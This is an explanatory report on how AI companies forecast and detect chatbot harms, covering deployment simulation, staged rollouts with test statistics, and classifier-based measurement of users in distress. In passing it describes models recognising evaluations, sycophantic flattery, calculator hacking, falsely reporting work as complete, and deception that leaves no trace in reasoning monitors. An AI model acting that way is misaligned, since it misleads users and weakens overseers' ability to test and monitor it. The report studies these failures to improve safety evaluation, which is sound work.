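The contrast partly reflects the choice of traditional evaluations, which were mostly coding tasks, competition mathematics and staged scenarios. The detector often recognised these from obvious cues such as exam-style questions, which checks for consumer harms need not contain. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that many of the company's existing evaluations also use real traffic and do not have this problem. Deployment simulation may offer little or no advantage over those evaluations in evaluation awareness.

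The measurements also cover only GPT-5.2, and awareness can differ greatly between models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Transformer, stated awareness was much more common in the later GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that is better at recognizing tests might detect clues in a replay that GPT-5.2 missed, such as gaps where OpenAI had removed personal details.

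### What a replay leaves out

Very rare behaviour is the easiest gap to quantify. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to almost certainly find it. They assumed the audit would always recognise a new behaviour that occurred at least ten times, and that there might be up to ten new behaviours.

In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times. The chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%, so the chance of missing at least one of ten such behaviours is at most 5%. A clean audit gives much less assurance about behaviours rarer than about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a fault affecting all of ChatGPT's traffic would occur about 90,000 times a day, based on the August 2025 level of three billion messages a day.

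The sample of 700,000 consisted of real conversations held after GPT-5.4 launched. For a simulation based on 200,000 earlier conversations, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 10 in 100,000. Known problems are easier to count because the classifier already has instructions for recognising them, and OpenAI puts the threshold for these at about one in 200,000 messages. Running more replays would lower both thresholds but cost more, and much rarer failures would still require targeted tests and red-teaming.

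The simulation also stops after one reply, so it cannot show how the user would have responded, and the new model is responding to a conversation that the old model's answers helped shape. The simulation can therefore miss cumulative harm, even if every simulated reply is realistic.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. It is therefore reasonable to use single replies to forecast these 20 behaviours, since the classifier judged only the final reply in each conversation. The experiments provide little evidence about harms that become visible only across several replies.

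OpenAI has separate tests for longer conversations. The GPT-5.6 system card describes simulated users who respond to the model and try to draw out unsafe replies about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In the self-harm test, 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, compared with 97.7% for GPT-5.4. The conversations are deliberately difficult, but the tests can reveal a decline that a single-reply replay might miss.

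Past conversations also underrepresent the new users and uses that a new feature may bring. Even without a new feature, rates of misbehaviour changed considerably from week to week while the same model was in service. For a typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also updating its system prompts during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, which should help with gradual changes but not sudden ones.

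A company cannot replay earlier traffic to test a product that has none. It could use conversations from a similar product, but a chatbot's records would not show what people will ask a new video generator to make. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some unknown problems appear only under the full range of real use.

Finally, the researchers excluded part of ChatGPT's existing traffic. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, which people may choose for sensitive subjects, and conversations with file attachments, such as a medical report that someone wants explained. They also left out conversations with ChatGPT's faster Instant models and studied only the Thinking versions.

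The method might have stopped the sycophantic update of April 2025. The flattery was visible in single replies, so replaying a few thousand ordinary conversations with the new version could have shown it. But someone would still have had to count flattery as a fault, and none of the 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracked for GPT-5.4 is ordinary sycophancy, although two come close. OpenAI's managers would also have had to give the result more weight than a favourable A/B test.

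### Simulated tools and customers

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can use tools. An assistant that reads email or edits files may use hundreds of tools in one task, and the company cannot let an unreleased model use a real person's accounts. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate what each tool would have returned.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

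Realism may not carry over automatically to each new model. In a similar test for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported that the simulated session won 42% of the time. Coding is also relatively easy to simulate because programmers keep detailed records of their files. An agent that manages someone's inbox and calendar depends on private information that changes constantly and that the company may have no right to copy for a test.

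A different approach is to simulate the customers as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its AI customer service agents in Brazil. Software creates customers with different requests and writing styles, who talk to the agent over several turns and react to its answers. Other software supplies made-up results when the agent uses a tool, so no real accounts are involved.

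The researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. The versions' average scores in simulation were highly correlated with their average scores in real conversations, though four versions is a small sample. Nubank then used simulation to develop a broader successor. In a live A/B test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for human support was 4.9 percentage points higher with the successor than with the old agent.

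This is good evidence that invented customers can help a company choose between versions, and the method can cover exchanges that replaying a single reply cannot. But the bank was testing whether an agent could handle well-defined requests about payment cards, and it is much easier to realistically simulate a customer with a missing card than a person who is slowly coming to depend on a chatbot. The live test also compared the whole new agent with the old one, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from simulation. The research team came from Nubank and Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

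### Public conversations for outside researchers

Outside researchers cannot normally see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of about one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish anonymised transcripts.

The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimated rates of misbehavior differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy may be enough to identify a large problem, but it is a weak basis for ranking similar models.

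*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that replaying WildChat conversations could expose a fault specific to one model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the replays at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations took place long before the model existed.

The collection is less useful for newer kinds of use. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. For six behaviours closely linked to tools and longer tasks, errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Short chats from 2023 are also unlikely to show emotional dependence that develops over months.

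Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, which may contain the only direct evidence of behaviours such as knowingly stating something false. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding this reasoning from the classifier raised the average error for this group of behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even with public data, outsiders can run the replay only after launch unless the company gives them early access to the model. They still need the company's production figures to check how accurate their estimates were.

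Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledged that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out the bias.

### Later forecasts and outside checks

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated estimates. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 replies might break the company's harassment policy before other safeguards acted. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned that its biases can be significant. For example, removing personal details from the conversations may have led the classifier to overcount fabricated facts.

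OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use after launch, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. The comparison would have been another test of the method, and OpenAI promised to make such comparisons a priority in future. Improving the method was sensible, but OpenAI could have kept a copy of the old measurement procedure to check the forecasts it had already published.

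The same document forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent its work as complete in about 30% fewer cases than GPT-5.5. The simulation showed no calculator hacking. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the typical error was still a factor of 1.5, so the changes had not made the simulation a close copy of the live product.

Measurement may also become harder as models change, because several of the classifiers rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that this model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, who helped develop deployment simulation, as "deeply worried" that models' reasoning is revealing less. If a model deceives users without leaving signs in its reasoning, both the forecast and the later measurement could be too low.

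No independent replication of OpenAI's results appears to have been published. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% success rate (12 of 13), but not that the forecasts had failed to beat an assumption of no change. OpenAI's researchers published that result themselves, along with their corrections and worst errors, which makes their account more credible. But they also chose the behaviours, supplied the classifier and controlled the private data. An outside team could repeat the WildChat replays, but to test the main forecasts it would need access to the model before release and to a sample of real conversations after launch.

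## What can a staged rollout catch?

A staged rollout gives a new model's answers to real users, so it can show what people do after reading them, which deployment simulation cannot. It works best on faults that are common and appear quickly. Detecting rare harms requires very large groups of users, and a harm that takes months to develop, or that people enjoy, may go undetected at every stage.

### From staff to everyone

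Software companies developed staged rollouts long before chatbots. Engineers often call a small early release a canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft released new versions of Office to successively larger groups of users and ran an A/B test within each group.

The first two stages below follow their guidance on size and duration. The later percentages come from an example in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) by Zhao, Liu and Deb, who built a rollout system at Uber. The harm measures were added to suit a chatbot.

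| Stage | Purpose | What the company watches | When it stops | How it rolls back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use: up to several thousand staff, about a week per group | Find crashes and plainly bad replies | Crashes, staff reports, whether the feature works | A serious bug, or a key measure worsens by about 10% | Switch the feature off for staff |
| Opt-in group: tens to hundreds of thousands of volunteers, 2–4 weeks | Find faults in more varied use and collect written feedback | The same, plus complaints and use of the feature | Reliability or another main measure clearly worsens | Return volunteers to the old version |
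| Small random share: 1% of users | Make the first fair comparison among ordinary users | Unsafe replies and complaints in the new and old groups | Harm rises significantly, or staff confirm a severe case | Send these users' messages to the old model |
| Larger random shares: 5%, 20%, then 50% | Find rarer harms and smaller changes | The same, broken down by type of user | The same, or harm concentrates in one group | Reduce the share to zero, gradually if the old model needs more computing capacity |
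| Full release | Give everyone the new version | Harm in comparison with a small group that keeps the old version | Harm rises and the company cannot repair it quickly | Restore the old version, if it is still available |

Uber's engineers controlled each feature with a feature flag, a setting that turns a block of code on or off. A company that releases a new AI model also has to keep the old one running so that it can switch users back. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 still took about a day, and a rollback can't undo advice that someone has already followed.

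Google's *Canarying Releases* advises judging a release by no more than a dozen measures, starting with the clearest signs of trouble, because staff may ignore a system that often raises false alarms. It also recommends comparing traffic on the new version directly with traffic on the old one. If 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails 20% of the time, the failure rate across the whole service is only 1%, which may look like normal variation.

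Comparing the same users before and after a release is less reliable than comparing users who have the new version with users who keep the old one over the same period. Google gives the example of a Monday release, where a before-and-after comparison would compare a weekend with a working day. A companion chatbot could have the same problem in December if people are lonelier over the holidays.

The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases, a form of staged rollout, can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that reach users (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). That is the company's own estimate, and flattery from a chatbot is much harder to recognise than a broken map.

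### How many users does a test need?

For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users, a company might want to know whether the new version doubles the rate. With equal groups on the old and new versions, the usual approximation for the number of users in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of users affected by the old version and p₂ the share affected by the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the versions are equally safe. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. Squaring the first bracket gives about 7.85, and the rest of the formula comes to about 30,000, so each group needs about 235,000 users.

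| Users affected, old and new version | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 and 10 per 10,000 | about 11,000 |
| 1 and 2 per 10,000 | about 235,000 |
| 1 and 1.25 per 10,000 | about 2.8 million |
| 1 and 2 per million | about 23.5 million |

For both doublings in the table, we would expect about 24 affected users in the old group and 47 in the new one. A rarer harm requires a larger test because it takes more users to produce that many cases. About 24 additional people would therefore suffer the harm during a test designed to detect the increase reliably.

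A company the size of OpenAI has enough users for this test. Two groups of 23.5 million each would together be about 4% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. An app with five million users could not run the test, so its makers could release a version that doubled a one-in-a-million harm and never find out from their own data.

Sample-size formulas designed for common events can underestimate the sample needed to detect a rare harm. One formula in *Safe Velocity* uses the variance of a single group, which works when the two groups vary about equally. But when a harm is rare, doubling its rate roughly doubles the variance. The formula would give 160,000 users per group, and a test of that size would detect the doubling only about 64% of the time.

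These figures also assume that the company identifies every affected user correctly. If its classifier wrongly flagged another 10 users per 10,000 in each group, the company would have to detect a rise from 11 to 12 per 10,000. It would then need about 1.8 million users in each group, nearly eight times as many.

The 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power are conventions, and they may be poor choices for safety. At 80% power, the test misses one in five real doublings. A false alarm may delay a company by a few days, while a missed problem harms users much more. If the company accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, it could keep 80% power with about 135,000 users per group.

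### Checking every day

The calculation above is valid only if the company checks the results once, at the end. A company that suspects harm can't reasonably wait several weeks to check. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that developers at Netflix who wanted to catch faults early repeated tests that were valid for only one use.

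Repeated checks make false alarms more likely because the difference between two equally safe groups fluctuates by chance. Each check is another chance to find an unusually large difference, and stopping at the first alarm makes that difference the result. With five equally spaced checks on accumulating data, a nominal 5% risk of a false alarm becomes about 14%, and with ten it becomes about 19%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) calculate in *Always Valid Inference* that the risk can more than double with 10,000 observations. If the checks never ended, a false alarm would be certain.

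Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. A simplified version needs data only on the affected users. Suppose equally large groups use the old and new versions. If the versions are equally safe, each case is equally likely to occur in either group. If the new version doubles the harm, about two-thirds of the cases should occur in the new group. The company starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 4/3 for each case in the new group and by 2/3 for each case in the old group. Each multiplier is the probability that a case occurs in that group if the harm has doubled, divided by the probability if the versions are equally safe.

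When the versions are equally safe, each case is as likely to raise the score by a third as to lower it by a third. The score's expected value therefore stays at 1, like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with £1. If the gambler cannot go into debt, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Similarly, if the company raises the alarm only when the score reaches 20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often it checks. Twenty cases in the new group and five in the old would give a score of about 42, which is high enough to raise the alarm.

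The method that Johari and colleagues describe averages such scores over many possible effect sizes, because nobody knows in advance how large the harm will be. A commercial testing service began using it in 2015. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related system at Adobe. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared ordinary and sequential tests in simulated surveys with no real effects, checking the results after every ten respondents. The ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the false positive rate of the sequential tests stayed below 5%.

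If the company can check at any time, detecting the doubling from 1 to 2 per 10,000 with 80% power could take about 378,000 users per group instead of 235,000, by Zhao and colleagues' formula. But the company would usually detect a much larger increase long before reaching that number.

Zhao and colleagues tested their system on Uber data by adding an artificial change of about 5% to a measure that averaged 70%. With hourly checks, the system caught the change in at least 97% of runs. A fixed, slow timetable took 58 hours on average, while a method that adjusted the number of new users to the estimated risk took 44 hours. At each stage, the second method calculates how many more people can receive the feature without too high a risk of exceeding a set loss, such as 1,000 users failing to get a trip. A chatbot company could instead set a limit on the number of users harmed.

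That test measured a frequent event, so useful evidence accumulated within hours. A one-in-a-million harm would take much longer to detect. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the absence of an alarm does not prove a feature is safe, because the group may be too small to trigger one.

### What the stages miss

A larger group cannot make up for a stage that is too short. If dependence on a chatbot takes two months of daily use to develop, a two-week stage will miss it even with 100 million users. The Office guidance allows two to four weeks for each of the later groups, or longer for the last. OpenAI's rollout in April 2025 took only two days, so everyone had the update before even the company's own staff could recognise the flattery.

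Feedback from volunteers can also mislead. Xia and colleagues describe a 2017 trial that changed the default view of Word on Android phones to make editing easier. Most volunteers who gave feedback liked the change. But use of the app rose only among people who had created or edited a document, about 30% of the group, and fell among those who only read documents. People also switched quickly out of the default view 13% more often. Microsoft redesigned the feature. The equivalent mistake with a companion app would be to test it on enthusiasts and then release it to people who are grieving or unwell.

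Even in a random group of users, an average can hide harm to a minority. Lindon and colleagues give the example of Netflix, where two versions of the software can have the same average delay before a film starts, although one leaves a few viewers waiting far too long. They therefore compare the whole distribution of delays. For a chatbot, this could mean checking whether more people spend six hours a day in conversation, even if average use has hardly changed.

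Harm to people who do not use the product is even harder to detect. Someone with the new version of an image tool might use it to humiliate a classmate who has no account, and a test that follows only users would miss the harm to the classmate. If the victim used the old version, the harm would make that version look worse. Google warns of a similar problem in ordinary software, where a faulty release can disrupt the group it is being compared with. A company could offer the tool in some regions first and compare reports from all victims there with reports from regions that do not have it. That comparison would have fewer independent units, and images could still spread to the comparison regions.

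### Satisfaction and return visits

A harm that users enjoy can improve the usual measures. Suppose 1,000 people each visit a chatbot five times a week and rate it 4 out of 5. A new version changes nothing for 900 of them. The other 100 become dependent on it, visit 20 times a week, lose sleep and see less of their friends. Total visits rise by 30%, from 5,000 to 6,500. If those 100 people also raise their rating to 5, the average rises to 4.1. The update looks like a success on both measures, even though it benefited nobody and left 100 people worse off.

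Ratings tend to miss this kind of harm because people usually rate a reply soon after reading it, and the harm comes later and elsewhere. Return visits do not show why people came back, which was also a problem with the A/B test of GPT-4o in April 2025. Metrics for ordinary software can mislead in similar ways. Xia and colleagues warn against judging a release by short-term revenue, because a company can raise it by showing more advertisements, which eventually drive people away.

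A better test would measure harm directly. A company could use a classifier to count users whose conversations show signs of dependence, and survey random samples of both groups about sleep, loneliness and time with other people. The samples should include people who stopped using the product, because otherwise an update that drove unhappy users away would seem to improve wellbeing.

The company would also need a long-term comparison group, a small random share of people who keep the old version for months. A normal rollout removes this group. In Zhao and colleagues' five-stage example, the comparison group grows along with the new group to 50% of users, then disappears at full release. After that, the company can no longer compare the two versions directly, just as slow harms may start to appear.

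A comparison group kept on the old model would have been useful for GPT-4o, although OpenAI would have had to start it well before April 2025, because the preceding version was sycophantic too. Comparison groups also have practical problems. Keeping the old model running takes computing capacity, and people in the group can try the new one on a friend's account. If the new version proves safer, the company should end the comparison early.

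### Stages by user or capability

A company can also stage a release by limiting who gets access or what the product can do. These limits serve a different purpose from releasing to a random share of users. A random 1% of users can show roughly what would happen to everyone, while a group of vetted businesses mainly shows what happens to businesses like them. Starting with vetted businesses may still prevent misuse or give them time to prepare.

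In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages of increasing capability. In February it released a small version and withheld the largest one, citing fears that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and in November it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training).

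The delay gave researchers about nine months to study misuse and ways to detect generated text. But anyone could download each released version, so OpenAI could not withdraw it or monitor its use. In August two computer scientists from Brown University released their own model, about the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which was only mildly reassuring because people who misused a downloaded model had no reason to tell the company.

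For GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, OpenAI limited both who could use the model and what it could do. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), even the company's staff could not use the model until it passed an alignment evaluation.

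OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, including some in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says this was to let businesses address vulnerabilities first. A day later, Astra began to reach Business customers and Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got limited access within days, though not in ordinary chat, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*. OpenAI had given no date for free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's audience.

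Fortune (2026) reported that the version for ordinary customers also refused advanced cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users it had flagged as potentially high risk. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a similar distinction in August, when OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These limits were a sensible response to the danger of cyberattacks, since defenders could start repairs before more people had the model. OpenAI would have learned much less from them about emotional dependence or bad medical advice. Cybersecurity firms are unlikely to use a model as a friend, and the single day before Pro subscribers began to get access was too short to study cumulative harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* does not say what result in one group would have delayed access for the next. OpenAI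 also had a reason besides safety for starting small, telling Fortune that the limited release would help it expand computing capacity for a very large model.

### An illustrative plan for a companion feature

The plan below uses invented figures and is not an industry standard. A company wants to add a companion to its app, which has 20 million weekly adult users. The companion is a character that remembers earlier conversations and can start new ones. The main measure of harm is the share of users who show strong signs of dependence in an eight-week period, such as saying they have given up seeing friends. In the existing app, that share is 5 in 10,000.

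| Stage | Who gets the companion | Duration | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 employees | 2 weeks | It responds safely in staged crises, and the off switch works |
| Volunteers | 5,000 adults, with weekly surveys and some interviews | 4 weeks | No severe harm, and no pattern of lost sleep or withdrawal from other people |
| Small random share | 300,000 adults, compared with 300,000 who do not get it | 8 weeks | No sequential alarm for dependence, and no worse survey results |
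| Larger random share | 2 million adults, compared with 2 million who do not | 16 weeks | The same, including among heavy users and people who live alone |
| Full release | All adults except 1 million in a long-term comparison group | 1 year of comparison | The company publishes the results and decides whether to keep the feature |

If none of the 5,000 volunteers suffered a particular harm, then by the rule of three its rate among similar people would be at most about 6 per 10,000. That limit is higher than the existing rate of dependence, so this stage can reveal obvious problems but cannot show that the companion is safe.

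The group of 300,000 is large enough to allow for people who ignore the new companion. If half of those offered the companion use it, and it doubles dependence among them, the rate in the whole group rises from 5 to 7.5 per 10,000. Zhao and colleagues' formula then requires about 252,000 people per group. The next stage, with 2 million people in each group, has an 80% chance of detecting an increase in dependence of about one-third among those who use the companion.

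The company would check the main measure daily with a sequential test. If it tested five harms this way, it could raise the score required for an alarm on each from 20 to 100. This would keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5% but require more users. Higher satisfaction or revenue could not cancel an alarm.

After a credible report of severe harm, the company would pause further expansion without waiting for statistical evidence, while staff investigated whether the companion had contributed. Among millions of users, some will have a crisis for reasons unrelated to the companion. If every such crisis ended the rollout, no such product could be released, even a beneficial one.

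Rollback needs particular care because people may have become attached to the character. Unless the character posed an immediate danger, the company would close it to new users at once and give existing users notice and a simpler version for a few weeks. The sudden removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 showed how badly people can react. Teenagers would not take part at any stage, since results from adults are weak evidence about teenagers. The plan also needs working age checks.

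The surveys would continue during the year-long comparison. With 5,000 answers from each group, the company could detect an average difference in loneliness as small as about 0.06 standard deviations. People in serious difficulty may be less likely to answer, so the company would still need to look for them in other ways.

### What staging costs

The first four stages of this plan take 30 weeks. A competitor could immediately release a similar companion with fewer safeguards and attract the same users. Delay can also harm users when the new version is safer than the old one. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests, so a slow rollout would have left more people with the more sycophantic model for longer. A company may reasonably shorten the stages for an urgent safety repair.

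Staging also gives people unequal access. Many paying customers complained when they could not use Astra at launch. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that Altman apologised and that OpenAI reset usage limits as compensation. Subscribers waited days, while free users had no promise of access. Giving users access in random order is fairer than giving paying users access first and provides better evidence about ordinary users, though it earns the company less money.

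The early group bears the risk for everyone who comes later. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million people, many of whom may not know they have a version that others don't have yet. In the illustrative plan, if the companion doubled dependence among its users, the eight-week test with 300,000 people would produce about 75 additional cases unless the alarm came early. Releasing it to all 20 million at once would produce about 5,000 over the same period.

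## How are harms found in live use, and what happens next?

Some harms develop only after a rollout has ended and everyone has the new version, so the company has to look for them in ordinary use. It may want to measure how common a known harm is, find one that nobody has thought of, or act when a particular user seems to be in danger. An estimate of how common a harm is can be sound even if the detection system misjudges many individuals, because the company can correct the total for those errors. But an accurate total doesn't help a user when the company wrongly closes their account or calls the police.

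### Measuring a known harm

The simplest method is to choose conversations at random, have trained people read them, and count those that show the problem. Random choice matters because complaints overrepresent the harms people notice. The company also has to decide whether to count users, conversations or messages. Some people have a hundred conversations a week and others have one, so the share of users who show a warning sign can differ greatly from the share of conversations or messages that do.

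Human review alone soon becomes impractical for rare harms. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users show a warning sign each week. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain about seven such users, and a count of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 14 in 10,000. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, the company would need to check about 550,000 users. A classifier therefore does most of the labelling, and people check samples of its work.

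People's labels are not always reliable either. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies to people in serious mental distress, and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. It may well be harder to decide from a few messages whether a stranger is psychotic, joking or writing a novel.

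### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In the same document, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI gave estimates for three kinds of warning sign in ChatGPT conversations. The company had written detailed guides for recognising each one and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions.

| Warning sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.01% showed such signs |
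| Suicide | 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible planning or intent | 0.05% contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% showed potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% showed such attachment |

The guide for emotional reliance separates healthy use from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model that damages a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. For suicide, the two columns use different definitions. The share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, while the share of users includes only people who wrote something explicit. Someone who only hinted at despair could therefore be counted in the share of messages but not in the share of users.

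The shares of messages look smaller than the shares of users partly because even a person in crisis writes about other things. In August 2025, the average user sent roughly 30 messages a week, so 100,000 users would send about 3 million. By OpenAI's estimates, about 70 of those users and 300 of their messages (0.01%) would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or just over four messages per affected user. Across three billion messages a day, 0.01% amounts to 300,000 messages.

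El Financiero's *El lado oscuro de los chatbots de IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, applied the shares to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time to get 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. OpenAI says the categories overlap, so adding these figures would count some people more than once. The number of people with at least one of the signs could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million.

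The estimates do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with so many users will have some in crisis. Some of them may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already unwell, and the replies may have helped some and harmed others. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who did not use the product, or who used a different version.

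A weekly figure is also a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. With a user base of constant size, the yearly share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania would be 0.07% if the same people were affected every week, and about 3.6% if different people were affected each week. The true figure is presumably in between.

OpenAI warned that the numbers could change substantially as it improved its methods, and that later measurements might not be comparable. Outsiders cannot assess those methods in detail. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the British newspaper the Observer, reports that even the members of OpenAI's wellbeing council do not know how the company calculated its psychosis figure. One member called parts of the process "opaque". OpenAI has explained in general terms what it looks for, but has not published how many true cases its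 system misses or how many of its flags are wrong.

El Financiero also reports Altman's earlier estimate that fewer than 1% of weekly users had an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The October figure for emotional reliance is consistent with that estimate, but "fewer than 1%" could include nearly 8 million people.

The quality of ChatGPT's replies to people in distress may be more useful for product decisions than the number of distressed users, because OpenAI controls the replies. OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% where users showed emotional reliance. Both estimates come from live traffic and compare the update with the version of 15 August. They are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not publish how often replies in live traffic fell short before the update.

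### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is a true case, and a classifier catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other conversations | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
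| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. This share is the classifier's precision, and the share of true cases it catches, here 90%, is its recall. OpenAI illustrates the same problem with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If the company simply reported the share of conversations flagged, it would announce a prevalence of 1.1%, nearly eleven times the truth. If it knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate:

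(1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%

The correction is very sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the company believed the rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, its estimate of prevalence would more than double, to 0.21%. If it believed the rate was 1.1%, the estimate would fall below zero. Any published figure of a few hundredths of a per cent therefore deserves caution.

Human reviewers can check the false alarms fairly easily. A random sample of 1,000 of these flags would contain about 83 true cases. The missed cases are much harder to count, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain none of the 100 that the classifier missed. If reviewers found none, the rule of three would let them conclude only that there were fewer than about 3,000 missed cases, so they could not rule out that the classifier was missing most of the true cases.

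A second check can greatly improve precision. If another system with the same error rates checked the 10,890 flags and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 810 true cases and about 100 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the second system tends to make the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging a short story about suicide, so precision improves less.

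Tracking changes in the number of flags avoids part of the problem, because a constant false-alarm rate affects every week equally. OpenAI caught a faulty o4-mini update in June 2025 after a rise in content flags. A company can also check the forecasts of a deployment simulation this way after launch. But in the example above, doubling the true cases would raise the number of flags by only 8%. A new slang phrase or a popular television series about suicide could cause the same rise without any increase in harm.

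### Finding a harm nobody has listed

Classifiers detect only the kinds of harm they are built to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that one of the first signs that ChatGPT was drawing people into delusions came in emails to Altman and other executives in March 2025, when OpenAI was not searching conversations for psychological distress.

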